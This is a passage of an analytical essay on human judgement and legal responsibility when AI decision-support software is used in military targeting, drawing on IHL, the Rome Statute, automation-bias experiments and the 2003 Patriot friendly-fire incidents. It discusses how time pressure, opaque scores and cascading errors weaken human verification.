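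Anna Rosalie Greipl of the Geneva Academy rejects the question of whether AI is better or worse than people at complying with IHL. In the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Systems and Humans in Military Decision-Making* (2024), she argues that this question treats software as if it reasoned about norms. It also does not reflect how armed forces work, since people build, operate and interpret these systems throughout. She would instead ask how people who work with AI can best uphold the law.

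Suppose that in every 100 buildings nominated as targets, analysts working alone would wrongly include 15 civilian buildings, and software would wrongly include 10. An officer with time to check each of the software's nominations against a separate source might catch 6 of the 10 errors, leaving 4, although she would probably reject some real targets too. With twenty seconds per nomination, she might catch none, and the force would attack all 10 civilian buildings with her approval. Comparing the analysts' error rate with the software's predicts neither result. Someone who cares only about outcomes may therefore have a reason to slow the process down.

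Heller accepts that human-machine teams need study, but warns that people also distrust good advice. He concludes that humans belong in the loop only if we cannot trust the machine. That seems too quick, because a person can improve the results of a tool that is better than she is, as long as she makes different mistakes. Greipl's question also doesn't help a state decide whether to remove the person entirely, and Heller notes that some states, including Ukraine, use autonomous weapons as direct replacements for soldiers.

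Some defenders of human control do not rely on comparing machines with people. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) takes no position on whether machines can outperform people, because its argument is meant to apply in either case. Even on Heller's view, someone has to judge whether a particular weapon is good enough for a particular setting, and he proposes replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification". The people who certify a weapon also need information, time and the power to refuse, so the outcome-based view still requires human judgement, but at an earlier stage.

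### When an operator approves a wrong nomination

In another version of the earlier example, the officer approves a strike on the building with a score of 0.87 after twenty seconds, having seen only the score and a map. The building is a taxi firm's dispatch office, with constant radio traffic and cars coming and going, and the strike kills eleven people. The developer had never tested the system on taxi offices, and the commander had set the pace of approvals after reading good test results.

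Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. Andreas Matthias introduced it in a 2004 article about machines that learn. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they know how it will behave and can control it, but the maker and user of a learning machine may both be unable to predict what it will do. Robert Sparrow applied the problem to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued against blaming the programmer, who may have warned users of the machine's limits; the commander, who could not have foreseen the particular attack; or the machine, which nobody can meaningfully punish. Sparrow held that fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

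In the taxi office case, unlike Sparrow's, a person approved the strike. Her approval does not close the responsibility gap, because everyone involved has a partial excuse. She did not know what the score meant, the developer did not know the town, and the commander did not know about taxi offices. Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, whom Bo quotes, describe the same pattern in strikes generally. The targeteer blames pressure from the commander, the commander blames the intelligence, and everyone can believe that someone else was at fault.

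Heller argues that the accountability gap is not unique to machines. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank commits no war crime, and neither does a bombardier whose bombs drift in an unexpected wind. Heller thinks the important question is whether machines would make unaccountable errors more often than soldiers do. Bo replies that we should not accept the existing gap as inevitable, because calling something a "mistake" can hide failures of the whole system. She seems right, and comparing error rates also ignores the number of attacks. If software halves the error rate per attack and the force attacks four times as many targets, there will be twice as many errors that no one answers for.

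Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described a different outcome, the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish found this in aviation, where blame continued to fall on pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. Bo sees a similar tendency in some accidents involving self-driving cars.

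The same could easily happen in the taxi office case. The log shows the officer's name next to "approved", but it probably doesn't record the decisions to allow her twenty seconds and to hide the sources behind the score. An armed force under pressure to hold someone accountable might therefore punish her, closing the responsibility gap by blaming the wrong person. The idea should not become a general excuse, though. If she had had an hour and an available drone but hadn't bothered to look, she would deserve a good part of the blame.

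Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a test in 2018 that doesn't depend on who pressed the button. They thought a system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

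The force wanted to attack headquarters and spare civilians, but the system responded to radio traffic and parked cars, which only sometimes indicate a headquarters. Tracking therefore failed at the taxi office, and the officer's approval did not restore it, because she had no way to notice the difference. Tracing fails for her too, since she did not understand the system. It might succeed for the person who set the nomination threshold, if he knew the usual errors and knew he would have to answer for them. If there was no such person, nobody had meaningful control, even though the log contains an approval.

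The test usefully directs investigators to people further up the chain. But it sets no standard for how closely a system must track human reasons, and every imperfect weapon fails the test to some degree. It is also a moral test, and courts apply other rules.

### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires both intent and knowledge for criminal responsibility. Under Article 30, a person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The war crime of attacking civilians is "intentionally directing" an attack against them.

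The officer is guilty if she knew that the building was a taxi office, but not if she sincerely believed that it was a command post. Heller notes that this is true even if her belief was grossly negligent. Her guilt is disputed if she suspected that the software was wrong and approved the strike anyway. Some legal systems would call this recklessness. Civil-law lawyers use the term *dolus eventualis* when a person foresees a harmful result and accepts the risk.

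Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reads Article 30 as excluding both, citing the ICC's case against the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga. Heller's general account of war crimes, by contrast, treats recklessness as enough. Whether recklessness is enough depends partly on the court. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully" and cause death or serious injury, and in *Galić* the ICTY held that "wilfully" covers recklessness but not negligence. A national court that applies the Protocol's standard could therefore convict an officer whom the ICC would have to acquit.

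Including recklessness would help less than one might expect. *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (Bo, 2021) examined indiscriminate attacks carried out with semi-autonomous weapons or AI support. According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, Bo found that most scenarios would not meet even this lower standard, because working with such systems changes what people perceive and think. A person has to notice a risk to accept it, so a more convincing display makes an officer less likely to suspect an error and therefore harder to prosecute.

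In her 2025 article, Bo expects the law to move towards standards based on knowledge and risk, but worries that courts might then hold operators responsible for taking known and unjustified risks. Operators are the easiest people to prosecute under such a standard because they made the last recorded choice, so a lower threshold could extend the moral crumple zone to criminal liability. Much would depend on whether prosecutors also asked who had decided to run the system at that pace. When Bo wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system.

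Prosecuting the developer is harder than Heller suggests. He imagines a weapon that confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills policemen. The officer who activated it didn't know about the flaw, but the programmer did, and Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. But at the ICC, an accomplice must act for the purpose of facilitating the crime. A programmer who knew about the flaw and kept quiet to meet a deadline would not usually have that purpose.

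Some war crimes may also not cover people who fail to act. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes a weapon that is programmed to hit military targets such as tanks but attacks a bus full of civilians. Suppose a supervisor sees this and could stop it, but does nothing. According to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a person can seemingly commit a crime by omission only if the crime requires a result. The Protocol's crimes do, because someone must die or suffer serious injury. The Rome Statute's crimes of unlawful attack require only conduct, such as launching the attack, so they may not cover the supervisor. This gap will matter more if Bo is right that people's work will shrink to supervision.

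### Commanders

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is much easier to prove than intent. Civilian superiors, such as the head of a company that supplies programmers, are responsible only if they knew or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes.

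The ICTY held in its case against Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, that the prosecution does not have to name the person who committed the crime if it shows that the perpetrators belonged to a group under the superior's control. If someone on a targeting staff knowingly fed false coordinates into a system, and investigators could not find out who, the commander could still be liable. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons create a new gap here only in the rare case where the culprit is both unknown and outside any chain of command.

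But Article 28 requires a crime by a subordinate. Nearly all scholars agree that a machine is not a subordinate, and an officer who honestly believed the score committed no crime. The commander of the taxi-office strike is therefore not liable under Article 28, even though he set the pace that made checking impossible. He could be guilty of a crime himself if he knew that the attacks would hit civilians, but a commander who merely never asked about error rates did not know that. This is a serious weakness from the human-centred point of view, because he had more influence than anyone over whether his staff could meet their duties. His legal position worsens after the first disaster because, as Heller argues, people who keep using a weapon they know has behaved unpredictably can hardly plead ignorance. Even then, an ICC prosecutor would have to show he knew that more civilian deaths would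 follow, not just that they might.

### States

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that counts as its own and breaches one of its obligations. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation if the case demands it. So the officer's 20-second approval is an act of the state, as are the purchase of the system and the design of the approval process.

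This makes state responsibility the best fit for errors spread over many people, because nobody has to find the one person who knew enough. State responsibility also changes what counts as feasible, since the state could have given the officer an hour to decide even if she had only twenty seconds.

Legal responsibility still requires a breach. The duty to verify targets covers only what is feasible, and many lawyers would say that a force broke no rule if it took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake. In that case, the families of the dead have no legal claim. To fill this gap, law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed a system of "war torts," under which states would pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful attacks.

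Finding a court is often the bigger obstacle. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can hear a case only if the states involved have consented, and individuals cannot bring one. National courts usually have to dismiss claims over what a foreign army did in war. In 2012 the ICJ ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing such claims over crimes from the Second World War.

Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down. The two states settled in 1996, before any judgment. The United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the victims' families and did not admit legal liability.

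## How AI can prevent people from meeting their duties

An officer can have the legal duty and the final say over an attack and still not make the judgement the law requires. Software can contribute to this by changing how she reasons or the information she reasons from, and sometimes by leaving her very little to decide. Time pressure makes all of these problems worse, but most of them could occur even when she has plenty of time.

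### Automation bias

People who rely too much on software may act on a wrong output, which psychologists call an error of commission. The officer made this error when she approved the strike on the taxi office. People may also fail to act because the software raised no alert, which is an error of omission. An officer makes this error if she never checks for a clinic because no warning appeared on her screen. In both cases, the officer fails in her duty to verify because she relies on the output instead of doing her own search.

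Some of the most alarming figures come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial photographs, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians, for 0.65 seconds apiece. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, after which they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, but they did not know its responses were random.

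In the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, participants changed their identification in 58.3 percent of the cases where the robot disagreed. They were right in 72.1 percent of trials before they heard the robot, but their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent when it disagreed. In the second experiment, with 423 Americans online, participants changed their identification in 67.3 percent of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 percent before they heard the robot to 41.3 percent when it disagreed. A plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box still changed people's minds in 65.1 percent of cases, so a humanlike appearance was hardly necessary.

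The participants were civilians, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not model real targeting. Participants may also have had good reason to defer. Those who gave way had been only about 50 percent confident in their first answer, got no feedback, and had nothing else to consult. A robot that was as accurate as the people in the laboratory, and made its mistakes independently of theirs, would have disagreed with them in about 40 percent of trials, or roughly five out of 12. The actual robot disagreed in six, a difference hardly anyone could have noticed. So the experiments mainly show how readily people defer when they are unsure and cannot check. An officer with only a score, a map and twenty seconds is in no better position than the participants, unlike an officer with a full intelligence file.

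In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied who is most likely to defer to AI. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They then usually received advice that was right or wrong at random and was described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer, compared with 25 percent for those with a middling background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate both their own understanding and the technology.

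This curve measures reliance, which is not an error when the advice is correct. The differences are also fairly small, and few people were near the top of the scale, since only 25 participants answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly. If the pattern holds in armed forces, a short introductory course on AI might make officers defer to AI more, which is the opposite of what the course's designers would want.

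Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets, who were training to become officers, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 civilians in the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the right answer from the picture, the cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of following the AI advice when it was wrong, compared with 18.2 percent for the civilians.

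This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that military training caused the difference. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became widespread. They got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, while the cadets got 77 percent. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, but acknowledge that they cannot prove what caused the gap. The cadets were also students taking a survey for a small amount of course credit, and no lives depended on their answers.

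The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues count this as well-calibrated trust. But in the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. In the field, even an accurate description may mislead, because the developer may have done the testing in a different country. An officer who has learned to respect test results would then be more likely to be misled than one who ignores them.

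Better software does not remove the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied. Someone who cares only about outcomes may not mind. Suppose one system gets 10 of 100 nominations wrong and the officer catches half of the errors, while another gets one wrong and she misses it. The second system leads to one bad attack instead of five. But she has stopped verifying its nominations, and if its error rate rises when the fighting moves to a new town, nobody is in a position to notice.

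In all of these experiments, the adviser gave a scripted verdict. A language model that gave fluent reasons for the same verdict could be more persuasive, but people could also check those reasons.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot is an American air and missile defence system that crews can run in semi-automatic or automatic mode. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working with it in the late 1970s, wrote for the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) that Patriot was one of the first American systems to bring "lethal autonomy" into combat. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft.

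On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading for the battery. The battery's crew queried the aircraft through the "identification friend or foe" system, in which friendly aircraft answer a radio signal automatically. It did not answer, so they fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

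The crew had about a minute to decide, and it was they who launched the missile. By the usual labels, humans were in the loop. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, makes clear how little they had to decide with:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, so they were very broad, and a descending Tornado met them.
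- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and had no wider picture of the airspace.
- Nobody had loaded one set of identification codes, and the Tornado's own transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about.
- The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

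The inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. It also found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

In the second incident, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed both cases. It described the operating protocol as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights through the same airspace. A classifier that mistook just one flight in 10,000 for a missile would raise about four false alarms for nine real missiles. The same base-rate problem reduced the officer's 0.87 to a probability of 12 percent.

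The Army had reason to expect identification problems with Patriot. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had shown that the system misclassified what it tracked, but that training and procedures did not take this into account. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports an Army briefing that said past exercises had also shown that the system positively identified few aircraft.

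Hawley attributes the incidents partly to automation bias among operators, but warns against blaming them too much. That seems right, since a crew without automation bias might well have fired too, given the same orders and the same screen. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that when procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is a decision higher up.

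Killing allied airmen by mistake does not breach distinction, which protects civilians. But the crew had to work out what was approaching, as an air-defence crew must when it detects an unidentified airliner. The Patriot units also did well at their main job, stopping ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board judged that they had certainly stopped eight of the nine and probably the ninth, and the missiles killed no coalition troops. A slower system might have saved the three airmen but might also have let a missile through.

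### Outputs that nobody can question

Patriot's engineers could have explained why the computer classified a descending Tornado jet as a missile, because people had programmed its criteria. The crew needed that explanation beforehand. With machine learning, it may be that nobody can give such an explanation, since even the developers may not know which features of a building produced its score.

An officer needs to see the reasons for a nomination to be able to question it. If an analyst tells her that a building is a command post because twelve encrypted calls came from the third floor, she can ask who lives there and whether anyone else uses that kind of telephone. If she sees only a score of 0.87, she may feel uneasy, but she would feel the same about every nomination on the list. She might then reject them all or, more likely, get used to the feeling. Article 52(3) sets out what she must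 do when in doubt about a civilian building, but it helps only if she can tell a doubtful case from a sound one.

Opacity also makes it harder to meet the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. Suppose the system nominated the building mainly because of eight vehicles parked behind it, and the vehicles leave an hour before the strike. An officer who knew the reason for the nomination would pause and recheck the target, but an officer who didn't would see no significance in the vehicles leaving.

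An explanation on the screen is not always a solution. Kahn and colleagues report that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For example, the software might highlight the aerials on the roof, and the officer might feel that she has now checked the target. But the highlighting shows her at most how the software reached its conclusion. She needs evidence from outside the system to determine whether the building is a command post.

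### Numbers that anchor a judgement

Anchoring is the tendency of people to stay close to a number they have just seen, even if it has little or nothing to do with the question. Experts do it too. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), German legal professionals rolled dice to set the sentence that a prosecutor would demand for a shoplifter, then chose a sentence themselves. The researchers had loaded the dice. Participants who rolled a nine gave almost eight months on average, and those who rolled a three gave a little over five.

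A casualty estimate is much more relevant than a roll of the dice, and it should influence an officer who is weighing expected harm. But it can also keep her from adjusting far enough when she has reason to depart from it. Suppose the program estimates six civilian deaths, and she then learns that families have moved into the basement. She might have guessed 25 if she hadn't seen the estimate, but having seen it, she may go up only to ten and feel that she has been cautious.

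A number can also anchor the value judgement. Six deaths look modest next to a cut-off of ten, so the decision-maker may ask only whether there is any special reason to object. She could answer that question honestly and carefully without considering the one the law requires her to answer.

Anchoring on a high estimate would pull people towards restraint, and a force could use this by reporting the upper end of the range. The sentencing experiment involved months in prison for an imaginary shoplifter, so the size of its effect is weak evidence of how strongly anchoring would affect commanders who are weighing deaths. But its finding that professional training in making a judgement did not protect people from the influence of an irrelevant number still applies.

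### Too much information, and the wrong information

Armed forces adopted much of this software because their staff already had more information than they could handle. Ekelhof reported that analysts can watch only 10 to 15 percent of drone video, so the video has to be filtered. Strict filtering exposes the officer to errors of omission because she never sees what the software leaves out, while loose filtering gives her more than she can take in.

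Suppose a system attaches a civilian-risk warning to 45 of the day's 50 target nominations, mostly because of an empty shed or a nearby road. After a week, the officer reviewing the nominations clicks through the warnings without reading them. She misses one about a clinic on the ground floor of a target building because it looks like all the others. She has failed to verify that the building has no special protection, but the log will show that she received and acknowledged the information. More data can therefore make her look better informed than she is. Too little data can be just as harmful, as a Patriot crew found when they had one radar track and no view of the surrounding air traffic.

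Old data can mislead in a less obvious way. A system may use a three-year-old property register to produce a score today, and an officer who sees today's date on the assessment will tend to assume that the evidence is equally recent. She is legally required to consider what an attack would achieve now, but her screen may not show that the army left the property two years ago.

Data can also be recent and accurate but describe the wrong place. Patriot's criteria were suited to anti-radiation missiles worldwide, but the British inquiry thought they should have reflected the threat from Iraq. The person making the final decision can rarely detect this kind of error, because nothing about the individual case looks odd. Whoever chose the data could have detected it, so the failure is a breach of the duty of constant care that occurs before any target exists.

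### Errors that pass from one system to the next

A target nomination may pass through several programs before anyone reads it. One labels vehicles in a video, another combines the labels with intercepted radio traffic to score buildings, and a third ranks the buildings. If each of five steps is right 95 percent of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, the result is right only about 77 percent of the time.

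The more serious problem is that people count the same evidence twice. Take the town where one in 50 of the buildings screened is a command post. A single score of 0.87 raised the probability to 12 percent. If three systems each gave a building that score, and their errors were independent, the odds would be

(1/49) × 6.7 × 6.7 × 6.7 ≈ 6.1,

which is a probability of about 86 percent. But if all three rely on the same misread radio signal, the second and third add nothing, and the probability is still 12 percent. The officer sees three systems in agreement either way. She believes she has compared sources, as verification requires, when she has really consulted one source three times.

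An AI's agreement can make people more confident even when it carries no information. In experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, a robot agreed with people at random, yet those who kept their answer after it agreed became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale.

One mistake can also distort both sides of the proportionality test. If the first program labels the taxi office a headquarters, the ranking program will give it a high military value. The casualty program may then count the people inside as soldiers and lower its estimate of civilian deaths. An officer who weighs these two figures conscientiously will still get the wrong answer.

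Armed forces still have reason to connect their systems. The Defense Science Board complained that Patriot, radar aircraft and warships did not share and match data as people assumed, and the British inquiry thought that a better picture of the wider airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. But a connection can correct an error only if it brings in data from an independent source, because another program that uses the same source will repeat the error.

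### Loss of skill

An officer can catch a system's mistakes only if she can do at least part of its work herself. She gets less practice as the system takes over routine cases, and most people learn to recognise unusual cases by handling routine ones.

Patriot crews went through something like this. Hawley describes how their role gradually changed over about 25 years, from operating the system to supervising it, without a matching change in training. The Army's inquiry criticised "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment", and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. This is evidence that crews never acquired the skill they needed. It is harder to say whether the automation also eroded skills that earlier crews had.

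People may also learn an AI's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants sorted images with the help of an AI that made systematic errors, then sorted more without it. In the third experiment, people who had worked with the AI made no fewer of these errors after it was removed. The bias also spread to ambiguous cases. The task was not military and was much shorter than a posting, so the study cannot show how years of use would affect an analyst.

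If the effect does carry over, though, it weakens an important safeguard. An analyst who has reviewed a thousand nominations may have come to identify headquarters the way the system does. When she examines the taxi office independently, she will be inclined to reach the same conclusion as the software, and her commander will count that as confirmation. Switching the system off would not immediately remove her bias.

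### Judgement that nobody makes

Armed forces have always divided up the work of targeting, and the law lets a commander rely on competent staff. But each person can end up answering a narrower question than the law requires them to answer together. The analyst checks that the building fits the category, a specialist checks that the casualty estimate is below the cut-off, and the legal adviser checks that the file contains both findings. The commander sees that everyone has signed. They may all have done their jobs properly, yet nobody has asked whether it is right to attack this particular building at this time, given the people inside.

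Software makes this more likely because it can drop doubts that a person could pass on. A human analyst can tell the commander that the evidence is adequate but something about the place bothers her, and the commander can ask what. A program passes on only the fields its designers gave it, so if there is no field for that kind of doubt, it never reaches anyone with the authority to act on it.

Engineers can also decide legal questions without anyone noticing when they choose technical settings. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold for nominations at 0.85 because this produces about 50 a day, which is as many as the staff can process. If officers treat everything above the threshold as good enough, she has also decided how much doubt the force will accept before it attacks a building. Article 52(3) covers that question, but nobody asked her to interpret it and she may not know it exists.

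The Tornado inquiry listed eight groups of contributory factors, from the programming of the computer to the planning of flight routes. Different people were responsible for them, and several of their choices were defensible on their own. For example, it makes sense to use broad criteria for identifying missiles if nobody knows which type is coming, and to react fast if many could arrive at once. Someone needed to ask whether these choices were safe together in airspace full of friendly aircraft. The Patriot crew were the last people who could have asked, and they had only a minute to do so.

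### When people ignore good advice

People sometimes rely too much on software, but they also reject it when it is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to them, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, and the crew overrode it under extreme stress. If they are right, the case Arkin used to show the weakness of human judgement is also an example of algorithm aversion.

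It is unclear how often people reject correct AI advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets did so in 44.4 percent of their easier rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent of theirs. These figures look too high. The advice was right in only about half of those rounds, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. The figures probably include rounds in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues also caution that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from people's confidence in their first answer.

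People seem particularly wary of machines that give moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, one participant wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and no participant with a robot adviser described following it blindly. These are self-reports, and people may defer more than they realise. Their distrust might also not help much in targeting, where software seldom offers an opinion on right and wrong. It supplies an identification and a casualty estimate, which sound like facts but can settle most of the moral question before anyone notices it.

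People also make many mistakes without AI. Before receiving any input from the robot, participants in the two drone experiments had misidentified 28 and 35 percent of the targets. Good advice would have helped them. Horowitz and Kahn found some evidence of this among people who had done badly in the practice rounds. When these people changed an answer on the algorithm's advice, they sometimes corrected a mistake and sometimes abandoned a right answer. The share of changes that were corrections rose from around 50 to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

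Decision support can also find civilians whom busy staff would have missed. A program might, for example, pick up a post from the families sheltering beside the warehouse. An officer who has learned to distrust software may dismiss that warning along with the bad target nominations, but warnings and nominations should be treated differently. If she wrongly sends back a nomination, she loses a military opportunity, though she can often look again the next day. The main exception is defence against an incoming missile, where hesitating can get people on her own side killed. The families will die if she wrongly dismisses the warning, and she may have neglected a feasible precaution.

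Participants in the drone experiments were less willing to change their minds when they had first identified civilians than when they had first identified enemies, which is the right tendency. A single rate of algorithm aversion hides this difference, so to find out whether its staff are too sceptical, a force would have to measure separately how often they reject the AI's nominations and how often they ignore its warnings.

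## The trade-off between speed and judgement

Armed forces buy decision-support software largely because it is fast. The human-centred approach would mean giving up some of that speed, so its advocates have to answer the military case for speed, which is much stronger in some situations than in others.

### The military case for speed

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described fighting as a loop of four steps, known as the OODA loop: observe, orient, decide and act. A commander who completes the loop faster than the enemy acts again before the enemy has responded to her last move, so the enemy keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas quotes a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command who thinks AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders must complete the loop.

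Some targets are also exposed only briefly. If a rocket launcher fires at a town and drives off five minutes later, a force that needs six minutes to verify the target will be too late to strike it, and the launcher may fire at the town again the next day. Delay can therefore lead to civilian deaths as well as the loss of military advantage.

Waiting is most dangerous in missile defence. In a hypothetical case, a radar detects a missile 90 kilometres away, flying at 1.5 kilometres a second, so the defenders have 60 seconds before it arrives. If an interceptor needs 25 seconds to reach it, the crew has at most 35 seconds to identify the missile and fire. Extra officers would not help, because they would have the same 35 seconds.

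Speed is also official American policy. In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, the US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, declared that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Most of the memo is about how quickly the department adopts new models, not how quickly an officer approves a strike. But it also orders monthly reporting on "operational cycle-time" for a set of projects, including one on AI agents for battle management. Staff who have to report cycle times have a reason to shorten their checks, unless someone also counts the errors that the checks catch. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, makes a similar point about forces that come to associate success with the speed and scale of targeting.

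### What people use the time for

In *Algorithms of war*, Stewart and Hinds (2023), who advise the ICRC on military matters and law respectively, argue that a slower pace gives people time to see more, understand more and develop more options.

Learning more about a possible target often means establishing a "pattern of life", a picture of who comes and goes around it and when. Software can search a week of video in minutes, but recording it still takes a week. Older footage is a poor substitute if people's routines have changed. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul during the evacuation of the city. The head of US Central Command said afterwards that his forces "did not have the luxury of time to develop pattern of life". Stewart and Hinds point out that earlier video of the city would not have helped much, because the Taliban takeover and the evacuation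 had changed how people behaved.

Understanding also takes time. An officer who has worked out a plan herself knows which alternatives she rejected and what would make her change her mind. If she gets a finished plan from software, she may know only what it recommends. Some options are also available only if she can wait. In an hour, an aircraft with a smaller bomb might arrive, or the residents might have received a warning and left. She might also find a way to avoid using force.

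Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that time pressure, limited attention and opaque software can together marginalise a person who still has formal authority over the use of force. This is the rubber-stamp problem, and time pressure is one of its causes.

More time does not always help. An officer who has spent 20 minutes on a file will probably gain little from another 20 if no new information is coming in. Stewart and Hinds rely on military guidance and examples, and do not measure how much extra time reduces errors.

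### Reviewers, minutes and missed errors

Simple arithmetic shows why volume matters so much. All the figures here are invented. Software nominates 60 targets an hour, and a proper check of each takes 20 minutes. The number of reviewers the force needs is

60 nominations × 20 minutes ÷ 60 minutes = 20 reviewers.

This is the minimum, because it assumes that nominations arrive evenly, nobody takes a break and no case is difficult. If the force has only five reviewers, each nomination gets five minutes.

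If the five reviewers still insisted on 20 minutes for each nomination, they would finish 15 an hour while another 45 joined the queue. By the end of an eight-hour shift, 360 would be waiting, many of them out of date. The force could leave those targets alone, since IHL never obliges anyone to attack, but it is more likely that someone would tell the reviewers to hurry.

According to an essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, a thousand strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That is correct if one person makes all the decisions in turn. Twenty teams working in parallel would have almost 29 minutes for each. A strike rate therefore doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the targets unless the number of people checking is also known.

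The expected number of wrong approvals is

nominations × share that are wrong × share of those errors that reviewers miss.

With 1,000 nominations, of which 10 percent are wrong, and reviewers who miss half of the errors, this gives 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 50. Now the software produces five times as many nominations:

- If reviewers still miss half of the errors, 5,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 250.
- If they have less time and miss 80 percent, 5,000 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 400.

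To get back to 50 wrong approvals at the faster pace, the force would need software that gets 1.25 percent of nominations wrong instead of 10 percent. A commander who looks only at percentages could overlook the increase in wrong approvals. If reviewers approve every sound nomination, the share of approved targets that are wrong rises from about 5 to about 8 percent, but the number of wrong approvals is eight times as high.

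A defender of speed could object that the force may have planned to attack the same 5,000 targets over five weeks instead of one. In that case the extra volume adds nothing to the total, and haste accounts only for the increase from 250 to 400 errors. A quicker campaign might also end the war sooner and save more people than the additional errors kill. The formula includes neither any lives saved this way nor the genuine targets that reviewers wrongly reject.

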